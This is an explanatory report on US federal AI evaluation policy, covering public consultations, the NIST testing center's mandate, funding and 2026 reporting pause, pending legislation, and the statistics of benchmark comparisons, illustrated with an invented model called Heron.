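# Federal AI Evaluation Standards, Independent Audits and Pre-Deployment Testing: What Companies, Civil Society and Researchers Tell the US Government

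## How federal consultations on AI testing work

US government agencies often request written advice from the public before they settle a policy. Such a request is called a consultation. Since 2023, agencies have held more than ten consultations related to AI testing, on questions ranging from how to measure what a model can do to what developers should have to report. Responses come from AI companies and their customers, trade associations, advocacy groups, standards bodies and university researchers. Agencies usually publish the responses online.

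Most consultations on AI testing come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which is also part of the Commerce Department and advises the president on information policy, ran the first large consultation. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) has asked about AI policy as a whole.

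### Evaluation, pre-deployment testing and audit

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Suppose a company has trained a language model called Heron. To measure its ability, the company's engineers give Heron 500 faulty programs to repair, and a script checks each repair by running the code. Heron fixes 340, or 68 percent. A fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring, like this one, is called a benchmark. To test a safeguard, the engineers type in 200 requests that Heron should refuse, such as requests for instructions for making a nerve agent, and Heron complies with six. The engineers picked the tasks themselves, and outsiders see the results only if the company chooses to publish them.

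Pre-deployment testing is evaluation that takes place before a developer releases a model to customers or the public. It includes tests by the developer's own engineers, but in policy debates people usually mean tests by somebody outside the company. Five weeks before launching Heron, its developer gives access to the federal testing center, a unit at NIST that opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice since. According to NIST (2026), the center runs automated evaluations of software engineering, reasoning and mathematics. It also assesses models for "dual-use" abilities, which serve attackers as well as legitimate users, in the cyber, chemical and biological domains. The center's staff find that Heron is much better than earlier models at breaking into networks. They tell the company, which can still add a safeguard or delay the launch, but the public may hear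 only that the tests took place.

An independent audit is an examination of a developer's systems, claims or procedures against stated criteria, by a party the developer does not control. Eight months after Heron's launch, an audit firm assesses the company against the promise in its published safety policy to repeat the refusal test before every major update. The auditor finds records of the test for only three of Heron's five updates and reports that the company broke its promise. It can reach that finding without access to the model, although it might also rerun the refusal test to check the figure of six failures in 200. Depending on the contract or law behind the audit, the report goes to the company's board, a regulator or the public.

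Others use these terms more loosely. In a 2023 notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, NTIA complained that people use "audit" and "assessment" in various ways and "without standard definition". Often an assessment is a company's internal review, and an audit is an outside review at one point in time. But NTIA also described internal audits, which are done by a developer's own staff and so are not independent in the sense used here. It distinguished "black box" audits, done without the company's help, from "white box" audits, in which the auditor has substantial access to the models and the processes around them. In Heron's case, a black-box auditor could repeat the refusal test on the public version but would never discover that two sets of records were missing.

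NTIA also warned that an audit with too narrow a scope can create a "false sense" of assurance. An audit that found no problems with Heron's refusals would not show whether Heron treats job applicants fairly. And if a hospital adapts Heron with its own patient data, an auditor has to decide whose data and whose decisions to examine, because neither the developer nor the hospital can vouch for the whole system.

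Federal documents also often use the term TEVV (testing, evaluation, verification and validation), which is the government's collective name for ways of checking an AI system. They refer often to evaluation standards too, which are agreed written methods for running, scoring and reporting an evaluation. Without a standard, a second laboratory might give Heron more attempts at each faulty program and report 81 percent, and nobody could say whether the two results conflict.

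### From notice to decision

NTIA's consultation on AI accountability followed the usual course. On 13 April 2023 the agency published a notice in the Federal Register with background, 34 questions and a comment deadline of 12 June. It opened a docket, the public file for a consultation's notice and comments, on the government website Regulations.gov. Commenters could answer any number of the questions and raise other points. NTIA asked them to give the number of each question they answered and to make specific, actionable proposals. It also told them to leave out confidential information, because it would generally post every comment unchanged.

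Four days after the deadline, NTIA (2023) announced that it had received roughly 1,447 comments and that a report with policy recommendations would follow. The report, published in March 2024, was not binding, and other agencies and Congress could decide whether to act on its recommendations.

The wording of an agency's questions strongly affects the comments it receives. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) covered agents, systems that combine a model with software tools so that it can act with little or no human oversight. It contained 24 lettered questions under five headings, and NIST marked nine of them as priorities for people short of time. One question was about the methods developers could use to anticipate and assess security threats while building an agent. NIST also said it did not want general information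 on chatbots or views on the misuse of agents to carry out cyberattacks. If a subject is nearly absent from that docket, this is therefore weak evidence that commenters did not care about it.

OSTP, by contrast, asked one main question in early 2025, when it was preparing the Trump administration's AI Action Plan: which policy actions should have the highest priority? The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, reproduced the text in *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action*. The request mentioned testing only in a long list of possible topics, as "technical and safety standards" and "explainability and assurance of AI model outputs", alongside chips, energy and export controls. Each response could be at most 15 pages long. OSTP published the more than 10,000 comments on 24 April 2025, according to Mondaq, and said it would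 use them again for a separate plan on AI research.

NIST often consults on a draft document instead of a list of questions, and the public record of these consultations is less complete. For its draft guidance on benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, the agency accepted emailed comments in any form, including mark-up of the text. The testing center wrote in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that it "does not plan to publish this feedback", though the emails may be subject to public disclosure. Readers therefore depend largely on commenters who post their own letters. Practice varies within NIST. For an earlier draft on the misuse of powerful models, listed in NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), people could comment by email or through a public docket. When NIST sought views in 2025 on an outline for a document about testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV),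 it said that submissions would become part of the public record and that it could still consider late ones for later versions.

That outline belongs to a project called Zero Drafts. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026), NIST collects views, writes a preliminary text, revises it after more comments, and then plans to submit it to a standards organisation, which may develop it into a voluntary standard under its own procedures. Comments to NIST can therefore influence the standard, but unlike in an ordinary consultation, the agency that collects them does not have the final say.

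### What an agency owes the people who write

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out how federal agencies make binding regulations. An agency must normally give notice of a proposed rule, let the public comment, and publish the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. Courts have inferred from these steps that the agency must also consider and respond to significant comments, a duty the Supreme Court described in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015).

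A comment is significant, roughly, if it raises a point that would give the agency reason to change the rule if the point were correct. This does not depend on how many people submit the comment. A single engineer might show that a proposed reporting threshold is impossible to measure, while ten thousand copies of a form letter may contain no significant point. The agency can still reject the engineer's objection, but it has to explain why. If it does not, a company or state that the final rule injures can sue. A judge can then strike the rule down or send it back to the agency, but does not decide whether another policy would have been wiser.

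A request for information (RFI) carries none of these duties. An agency uses it to gather views before it proposes any rule, and a request for comment on policy, like NTIA's in 2023, works the same way. Neither ends in a binding decision, so a commenter whose advice the agency ignores has nothing to challenge in court. The agencies therefore promise little. OSTP said it would take comments on the Action Plan "into consideration", and NIST wrote only that responses on agent security "may inform" its work. CAIDP nonetheless told people writing to OSTP that they were "entitled to a 'reasoned response'" to their recommendations. The law on RFIs does not entitle them to one, though it is fair to want one from a government that has asked for their opinion.

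As with an RFI, NIST can adopt or disregard comments on draft voluntary guidance. Companies do not have to follow the final version unless a contract or a law requires it.

Only one of the main consultations on AI testing concerned a proposed rule. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that developers of the largest models report to it every quarter, including on the results of certain safety tests. The proposal was based partly on Executive Order 14110, which President Biden had signed in October 2023. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had issued a final rule. An agency must give reasoned answers to comments only if it issues a final rule, so the people who commented on this proposal never received them.

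### The main consultations

| Open for comment | Agency | What it asked | Comments, where known | Outcome or status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 April to 12 June 2023 | NTIA | Which policies would support credible audits, assessments and certifications of AI? (34 questions) | About 1,447 | Report in March 2024 |
| December 2023 to 2 February 2024 | NIST | How should it carry out its tasks under Executive Order 14110, including guidance on evaluation? | | Closed; Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
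| 11 September to 11 October 2024 | Commerce Department | Should developers of the largest models have to report on their models and tests? (proposed rule) | | No final rule before the revocation |
| 6 February to 15 March 2025 | OSTP | Which actions should have priority in the AI Action Plan? | Over 10,000 | Plan published in July 2025 |
| September to October 2025 | OSTP | Which federal rules hold back the development or use of AI? | | Closed |
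| 8 January to 9 March 2026 | NIST, for the testing center | How can developers and users measure and improve the security of AI agents? | | Closed |
| 30 January to 31 March 2026 | NIST, for the testing center | Is the draft guidance on benchmark evaluations (NIST AI 800-2) useful, correct and complete? | | Closed; no plan to publish comments |
| 7 August to 6 October 2026 | NIST | Is the draft framework for designing evaluations (NIST AI 200-2) flexible and broad enough? | | Closed |

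NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) offers organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, was supposed to lead to one further consultation. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), called on the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt, or override, conflicting state laws. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, was to open the proceeding within 90 days after the Commerce Department published a list of "onerous" state AI laws, which was due on 11 March 2026. "We're going to initiate a proceeding," Carr said, according to FedScoop.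 But Commerce had not published the list by 24 April, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported, so the 90 days had not begun.

The FCC had most likely still not opened the proceeding by the end of November. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), dated 29 November, surveys the main federal moves against state AI laws. It covers the executive order, a White House framework for legislation and a policy statement on which the Federal Trade Commission sought comment in July, but does not mention an FCC disclosure proceeding.

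An earlier FCC inquiry is easy to confuse with the missing one. In autumn 2025 the commission asked about obstacles to building telephone and internet lines, and Digital Policy Alert notes that it included a question on whether state AI laws might prohibit telecommunications services. Comments were open from 17 November to 17 December. The FCC also takes reply comments, which respond to the first round, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), a privacy group, filed some jointly with two other organisations. State attorneys general objected on both substance and procedure. Regulatory Oversight reports that they considered the FCC's references to AI too vague to meet the Administrative Procedure Act's requirements for making a rule, partly because the commission had not defined AI. If they are right, the FCC would have to publish a proposal specific enough for people to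 criticise before it could make a binding rule on AI.

### The kinds of commenter

NTIA said in 2023 that it wanted to hear from people in policy, law, business, academia, technology and advocacy, and the dockets include comments from each group. The developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, comment both under their own names and through trade associations. Businesses that build products on those models have a separate stake, as do the security and audit firms that might be paid to check them. Standards bodies take part because NIST's drafts may later come before them. NIST's draft benchmark guidance drew comments from university researchers, including Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), and from the civil rights organisations that signed the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft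 Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). State officials write when an agency raises preemption. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025), for example, announced a letter to the FCC that Rob Bonta had joined with 23 other attorneys general. Private citizens can also comment, without a lawyer or technical qualifications.

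## The federal testing center: its mandate, money and independence

The federal testing center has no power to demand a model from a company or to stop a launch. It tests models that developers agree to share or that anyone can download, and nobody has to act on its findings. AI companies, think tanks and advocacy groups have nonetheless asked the government to keep and enlarge the center. They disagree about how much money it needs, what companies should get in return for cooperating, and who in the government should control it.

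The Biden administration announced the center, then called the AI Safety Institute, at a summit in Britain in November 2023. According to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an online reference page, it started with $10 million, and Elizabeth Kelly became its first director in February 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with it in August 2024. The center and its British counterpart also evaluated Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first joint test by the two governments.

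No law had created the institute. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* described it as set up "on a temporary basis" and urged the Trump administration to work with Congress to continue its work. President Trump had just revoked Biden's main order on AI when OSTP opened its consultation on the AI Action Plan in February 2025. Comments to OSTP on testing were therefore partly about whether the institute would survive.

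### What companies and think tanks asked for in 2025

Anthropic (2025) wanted the government to be able to assess any powerful model quickly, "foreign or domestic", for uses relevant to national security. It reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had become better at helping with some parts of biological weapons development, both in its own tests and in voluntary exercises with the US and British institutes. It also reported that R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released for anyone to download, answered most of Anthropic's questions about such weapons even when the questioner's bad intentions were obvious. Agreements with American developers would not have let the government test R1 before its release, so the government also needs testers who are ready to start when such a model appears.

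Anthropic therefore asked the administration to preserve the institute and build on its agreements with companies. It also wanted NIST to develop national security evaluations with the intelligence agencies and the departments of Defense and Homeland Security. The testers would need colleagues who know both AI and national security. They would also need classified computing, in the cloud and on government premises, because a realistic test of a weapons question may contain classified information.

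Anthropic did not ask in its letter for the institute to have statutory authorities, although Just Security, a law and policy journal, reported in a roundup of the letters that "Anthropic and others" wanted this. The company wrote that developers should have to test their systems if there is evidence of critical national security risks, and that the government must first be able to produce and weigh that evidence. It did not say who would decide whether the evidence was sufficient.

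In OpenAI's letter, Chris Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, proposed a partnership that companies could join on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". The Commerce Department would oversee it, "perhaps by reimagining the US AI Safety Institute". In return for joining, a developer would get a single "front door" to the whole government instead of dealing with each agency separately. Through it, the developer could consult national security experts, test models on secure federal premises and receive classified intelligence on threats such as Chinese espionage. The government would also check foreign models for back doors.

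In return, participants would get an easier route to government contracts, protection for the information they shared, and exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year and put the whole proposal under the heading of preemption. He acknowledged in a footnote that overriding state laws would take an act of Congress, so the Commerce Department could set up the program but could not grant the exemption, which was the main benefit. He proposed no minimum amount of information that a company would have to share to qualify for the exemption, so a developer might join, disclose little and still avoid a state's safety rules.

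CAIDP put "Fully fund the AI Safety Institute" among its ten recommendations but gave no figure. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, wanted to preserve and "refocus" the institute because it feared that states would otherwise write conflicting rules. Google and two think tanks, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), stressed cooperation with private laboratories and intelligence agencies, according to Just Security. They were concerned about espionage and about chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Google also opposed mandatory disclosures that could reveal trade secrets, which limits how much it would want to share through that cooperation.

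The two think tanks' own summaries are broader. Chilukuri, Depp and colleagues (2025), in *The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan*, recommended strengthening the government's ability to understand AI's opportunities and risks. They wrote as individuals because CNAS takes no institutional positions. CSET asked the government to support research into testing methods and establish "authoritative benchmarks".

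In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and directed it more towards national security and foreign AI. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, had recommended a similar change in its letter to OSTP. The Action Plan, published a month later, gave the center a long list of tasks, from recruiting AI experts to comparing American models with Chinese ones. But the plan only said what agencies "should" do, so it wasn't binding, and the center still had only a few million dollars for the work.

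### What the work would cost

In 2026 IFP estimated what those tasks would cost. It based its staffing estimates for each task on conversations with evaluation organisations and staffing at the British institute, then added computing and contracts. It costed two versions of the center. The "limited" one, at $26 million a year, could run basic tests on new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, such as help with weapons and cyberattacks. The "equipped" one, at $84 million, could carry out everything in the Action Plan, including frequent testing and close work with the intelligence agencies.

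| Dollars a year | What the figure is |
|---|---|
| 10 million | The institute's first budget in 2024, and the most that Congress provided for fiscal 2026 |
| About 15 million | All funding in fiscal 2026, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund |
| 20 million | Limit in the bill that the House Science Committee approved in June 2026 |
| 26 million | IFP's "limited" center |
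| 27 million | The White House's request for fiscal 2027 |
| 84 million | IFP's "equipped" center |
| 100 million | Limit in an amendment that its sponsor withdrew in June 2026 |

Most of IFP's $84 million would go on staff. IFP assumed a salary of $195,200 for each technical employee, or about $350,000 with benefits and other costs, which implies a center of somewhat under 200 people. It set computing at only 8 percent of the cost of staff and overheads, or less than $6 million. That figure is a guess, and computing costs can rise quickly because finding out the most a model can do means trying many different set-ups. Staff then have to read long records of the model's work to see whether it solved a problem or found a way around it.

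The American center is usually compared with the British institute. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the institute's funding at almost six times the center's and its staff at more than three times. The Associated Press put the funding ratio at eight to one, but it left out the loan. Both ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million, close to the budget for IFP's equipped version. Transformer also found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their newest models listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none discovered by the American center. This is a rough measure, since developers choose what to include, but it fits the difference in size.

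Congress could close the gap with a larger appropriation. IFP also pointed to money the executive branch already controls. NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, of which roughly 70 percent is flexible, and the Commerce Department has a fund for one-off investments. Other agencies could pay the center to run evaluations for them or lend it staff, though IFP thought these measures were too small to support even the limited version.

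More funding may not be enough to hire the right people, because most government salaries are capped. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, estimates that AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the cap, and senior researchers five times or more. FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, a policy proposal from outside the OSTP consultation, recommends a federally funded research and development center. Such a center works for an agency under a long-term contract but sits outside the civil service and can set its own pay. The best-known example is NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs.

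The laboratory would study how to measure AI models, test them for security flaws and advise the Commerce Department on export controls. FAS described a prototype with dozens of researchers that would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. It compared the full version to an existing software institute with about 700 staff and a budget of $130 million. The federal testing center would remain inside the government and supervise the laboratory.

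FAS hoped that freedom to publish would attract researchers who would never join the civil service. That freedom depends on the sponsor, and FAS noted complaints that the Department of Energy had micromanaged its own laboratories. The Commerce Department would also have to show that no existing organization could do the work. Recent centers of this type took about 18 months to set up after the first announcement, which FAS acknowledged is a long time in AI. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, another FAS paper, proposes keeping the work at NIST, in an enlarged center called CAISI+ that would also coordinate the government's response to an AI crisis.

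### The halt to published reviews

Control over the center began to shift in April 2026, when Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They were Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. That month Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, became the center's director. The White House removed him after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. His replacement, Chris Fall, welcomed new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May, Cybersecurity Dive reported, but the Commerce Department later removed the details from its website without explanation.

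On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a separate, classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of frontier models. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told the center to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect, though it could keep testing models and sharing results inside the government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work the center was already doing. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. The Journal's sources were anonymous, but the Associated Press found in November that the center had stopped publishing.

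The pause came in a month when outsiders had particular reason to want the center's findings. In mid-June Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led to the withdrawal of its most capable models, Mythos and Fable. According to Transformer, the center seems to have tested the model in question a few days earlier, with little effect on the decision. Other people had more influence. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that Amazon took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing. Bessent also clashed with Cairncross, who thought the Treasury had become too involved. Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough.

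Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected to the pause in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June. Budd (2026) supported a role for the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service, and praised its cybersecurity expertise. But he asked the White House to let the center work alongside the NSA and to publish the center's research "to the extent possible". He argued that outside researchers build on published findings and that companies had used the center's reports on DeepSeek to avoid unsafe Chinese models. A secret report on a downloadable Chinese model would be of little use to a business deciding whether to install it. The center had published its review of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May, less than six weeks before news of the pause.

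In August members of Congress began to ask why the reports had stopped. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the center more money and support. Fall resigned after a few months as director, and the head of NIST became acting director. In October The Information reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official told The Information that the change was needed because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

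The Associated Press described a looser arrangement the following month. The story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), uses the center's newest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had recently asked the center's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the center.

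Neither report includes an example of a finding that somebody changed, but outsiders would have difficulty spotting one because no reviews are published. The new arrangement could also help with the problem that appeared in June, when the center had technical knowledge but little say in the decision. Working for the people who make the decisions might give its staff more influence, but it would also make them dependent on those people's approval.

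### Writing the center into law

On 25 June 2026, the day before Budd's letter, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to write the center into law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, sponsored by California Republican Jay Obernolte, would also rename the center the Center for AI Security and Innovation. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. That amount is a limit, and Congress would decide in a separate law how much to provide.

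The main argument for the bill is stability. The center exists because successive Commerce secretaries have wanted it, and a hostile administration could close it without asking Congress. Recruiting would also be easier for a permanent office, since few researchers want to give up a company salary for a job that might disappear. Developers would have a more dependable partner than the current center, which has had three names in three years.

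Committee members disagreed about how large the center should be. Obernolte called his own bill's $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying that nobody yet knew the right figure. Two people familiar with the talks gave Transformer another explanation, that House rules capped the authorisation at $20 million. Obernolte also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove a limit on the number of "critical technical experts" the center could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported more money but did not want to endanger the bill. As it stands, the bill would authorise less than the $27 million the White House had requested for the first of those years.

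A more basic objection is that the bill would give the center little that it lacks. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with the extra money the center could do work similar to what it does now, "maybe a little bit better". Companies could still refuse to share a model, and officials could still ignore the results. Establishing the center in statute would not by itself stop a president from removing a director or an administration from withholding a report. Congress would have to write those protections into the law. The events of 2026 are therefore a good argument for some statute, but a weaker one for a bill that mostly makes the existing center permanent.

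*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025), proposed increasing the center's influence without giving it new powers over companies. The government would designate it the lead agency for AI risks, and other departments would have to work through it. IFP wants Congress to empower the center to advise senior officials and frontier AI companies directly, with a budget of at least $84 million. Neither change would oblige anyone to follow the center's advice, but in a dispute like the one over Mythos and Fable, it would have had a recognised place in the discussion.

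Few people in Congress seem to oppose the center itself. Its prospects suffer more from the measures bundled with it. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also drafted a much larger bill that would combine a permanent center with preemption of many state AI laws. Most Democrats thought the preemption was too broad, and Transformer wrote in July that this had all but ended the bill's chances in the current Congress. The AI Security and Innovation Act was partly an attempt to pass one piece of the larger bill separately.

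The separate bill had probably not become law by November. The center was then using a different name from the one in the bill, and the Associated Press described its $10 million budget and lack of a director without mentioning a new statute. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and Obernolte would have to introduce it again.

### NIST or an intelligence agency

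IFP's 2025 letter contains the clearest case for keeping the work at NIST. The agency can hire flexibly, pays well by government standards, specialises in measurement and has the trust of industry. The center had already recruited a strong technical team, which by 2026 included Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's research on aligning models. But IFP also warned that national security is not NIST's mission, and that without clear demands from the White House its staff would tend to write general guidelines instead of answering urgent questions about particular models. IFP therefore wanted the center to stay at NIST but report directly to national security officials.

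The NSA, by contrast, knows how foreign governments attack computer networks and already has the cleared staff and classified systems that Anthropic wanted for the center. Executive Order 14409 relies on this expertise by having the NSA develop the classified benchmarks with the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. However, the order's benchmarks measure only cyber capability. Testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen requires different experts, and IFP expected the center to develop those tests with the departments of Energy and Homeland Security.

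Secrecy is useful for some results and harmful for others. Suppose government testers find that Heron, the invented model from the previous section, can break into the control system of a common type of water pump. Publishing the method would help attackers, so the testers should tell Heron's developer and the pump's manufacturer in private. Publishing Heron's overall score would reveal much less, and it could help water companies decide how quickly to improve their defences. The Associated Press drew a comparison with federal crash tests, whose results the government publishes for car buyers. An intelligence agency could also release scores, but its habits and rules favour keeping them secret.

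Trust is harder to judge. Leading developers worked with the center under two administrations, and OpenAI asked for it to be strengthened a week before news of the pause. Developers may be more cautious with the NSA, because it also breaks into foreign networks and they might wonder what it will do with a model's ability to find software flaws. The Commerce Department has its own conflict of interest. Its main purpose is economic growth, so testers there may face pressure to go easy on American companies. For this reason, some members of the Science Committee have considered moving the center to the departments of Energy, War or State, according to Transformer.

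Dividing the work between agencies would avoid some of these problems. NIST could develop and publish the methods and test for most risks, while the NSA examined the most sensitive cyber capabilities. This is close to what Budd requested. One of the projects in FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) would add independent assessment to the order's process, along with published criteria for the government's "trusted partners". It would be hard to decide which agency prevails when they disagree about a model or about what to publish. In June 2026, the officials who wanted secrecy prevailed. Obernolte's bill leaves the center at NIST for now. The bill calls for a study of whether the center should move elsewhere in the Commerce Department or become a separate agency there, and whether it needs more authority and money.

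## Standards for how AI systems are measured

Whichever agency tests AI models, its results can be compared with a developer's only if both measure in roughly the same way. NIST has no power to impose a method, so it drafts voluntary ones and asks for comments. The commenters whose letters are public generally support the effort, but they disagree about what to measure, who should decide the final text, and whether anyone knows enough yet to write it.

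### What a standard has to settle

An evaluator first has to state the claim that a test is meant to support. Five hundred repair tasks can show that Heron repairs a certain kind of faulty program, but not that it could replace a maintenance engineer, who also decides which faults matter. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) criticise the habit of giving models college admission tests and professional exams. Examiners designed those tests for people, and a model's good marks can give a distorted picture of progress.

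The test items should be new to the model. If Heron's developer trained it on web pages that include the 500 faulty programs and their repairs, Heron may have memorized the answers, a problem called contamination. One remedy is to keep the items secret, though outsiders then cannot check them for mistakes. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NIST launched a program called AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models on data that only NIST supplies. The program will start with large models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

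A standard also has to cover how the evaluator prompts and equips the model: the wording of the instructions, the software tools, the time limit and the number of attempts. The right set-up depends on the purpose. A hospital comparing two products wants the same conditions for both, but a government tester looking for a dangerous ability wants the set-up in which the model performs best, because an attacker will look for it too. The search for that set-up is known as elicitation. A guide to automated evaluations published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of government AI institutes, treats elicitation as part of designing a test.

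Scoring a code repair is simple when a script can run the repaired program. For essays or advice, evaluators often use another language model as the judge. The National Fair Housing Alliance tested whether several models steered home buyers by race when recommending houses. It found that the test could break if a supplier withdrew a judge model. Staff who read the raw answers also found invented content and faulty prompt templates that the automatic scoring had missed. Answer keys can also be wrong. Researchers at Princeton University found that grading errors in τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, made confident and correct agents look overconfident.

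Finally, the report must give enough detail for someone else to repeat the test, including the exact version of the model. Gruetzemacher, Kilian and colleagues point out in *Envisioning a Thriving Ecosystem for Testing & Evaluating Advanced AI* (2024) that further training can remove a model's safety restrictions. A hospital that has adapted Heron with its own data may therefore learn little about its copy from a refusal test on the original.

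### When two scores really differ

A report also needs a margin of error, because the questions on a test are only a sample of those an evaluator could have asked. Suppose model A gets 62 percent of 200 independent questions right and model B gets 68 percent. Questions are independent if a model's result on one doesn't help predict its result on another. Ten questions about the same paragraph would not be independent, so they would count as fewer than ten.

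For a score p on n questions, the usual 95 percent margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For model A, that is 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38/200), or about 6.7 percentage points. For model B it is about 6.5 points. The margin on the difference between them is larger than either, because both scores are uncertain:

1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38/200 + 0.68 × 0.32/200) ≈ 9.3 points

The observed difference is 6 points in B's favour, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 points in A's favour to 15 in B's. The test therefore does not establish which model is better, and a developer who announced that B was better may be reporting a result due to chance.

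The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many. About 484 questions per model would bring the margin on the difference down to 6 points. If B really were 6 points better, a test of that length would detect the difference only about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take almost 1,000 questions per model.

This calculation treats the two sets of answers as separate samples. If both models answered the same 200 questions, the evaluator could compare them question by question. If their results differed on only 30 questions, with B right on 21 and A right on nine, the scores would still be 68 and 62 percent. But the margin of error on the difference would fall to about 5.3 points, which is smaller than the six-point gap between the models. If their results differed on 80 questions, with B right on 46 and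 A right on 34, the margin would be about 8.7 points, which is larger than the gap. Two honest laboratories with identical scores could therefore disagree about whether the difference is statistically significant, depending on whether they kept the results for each question.

They could also be answering different questions. NIST's *New Report*, an announcement from February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, or performance on the larger universe of similar questions. If models A and B gave the same answers every time, there would be no uncertainty that B won on these 200 questions, by 136 to 124. The margin of error matters when someone uses the result to predict how the models will do on other questions, as most readers of a leaderboard do. NIST found that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark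 accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

The report behind that announcement, NIST AI 800-3, also tested a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model. Applied to results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks, this method usually gave narrower margins of error than averaging, but it required more assumptions. It also showed differences that an average hides. The AI models scored about 83 percent both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid, but on the table problems they were more likely to get a given question consistently right or consistently wrong.

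For software that acts by itself, this inconsistency may matter more than the average score. If an agent scores 70 percent and always fails on the same tasks, its owner can avoid giving it those tasks, but if it fails on different tasks each time, the owner cannot rely on it for any of them. The Princeton researchers ran 14 models on each task five times, in more than 500 benchmark runs. They found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability improved only marginally. The researchers called their results preliminary, and models have improved greatly since, but a test that runs each task only once would still miss this problem.

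### NIST's drafts and what commenters want changed

The broadest draft is the TEVV "zero draft", which is intended for a standards organisation. NIST (2025) described it as an overarching framework to help people design suitable tests for a particular system. It would fit around the testing standards of ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies that work together on AI. It would define terms and help an organisation choose methods that suit its goals. But NIST says the draft will not focus on specific methods, so it would not specify how many attempts to give Heron.

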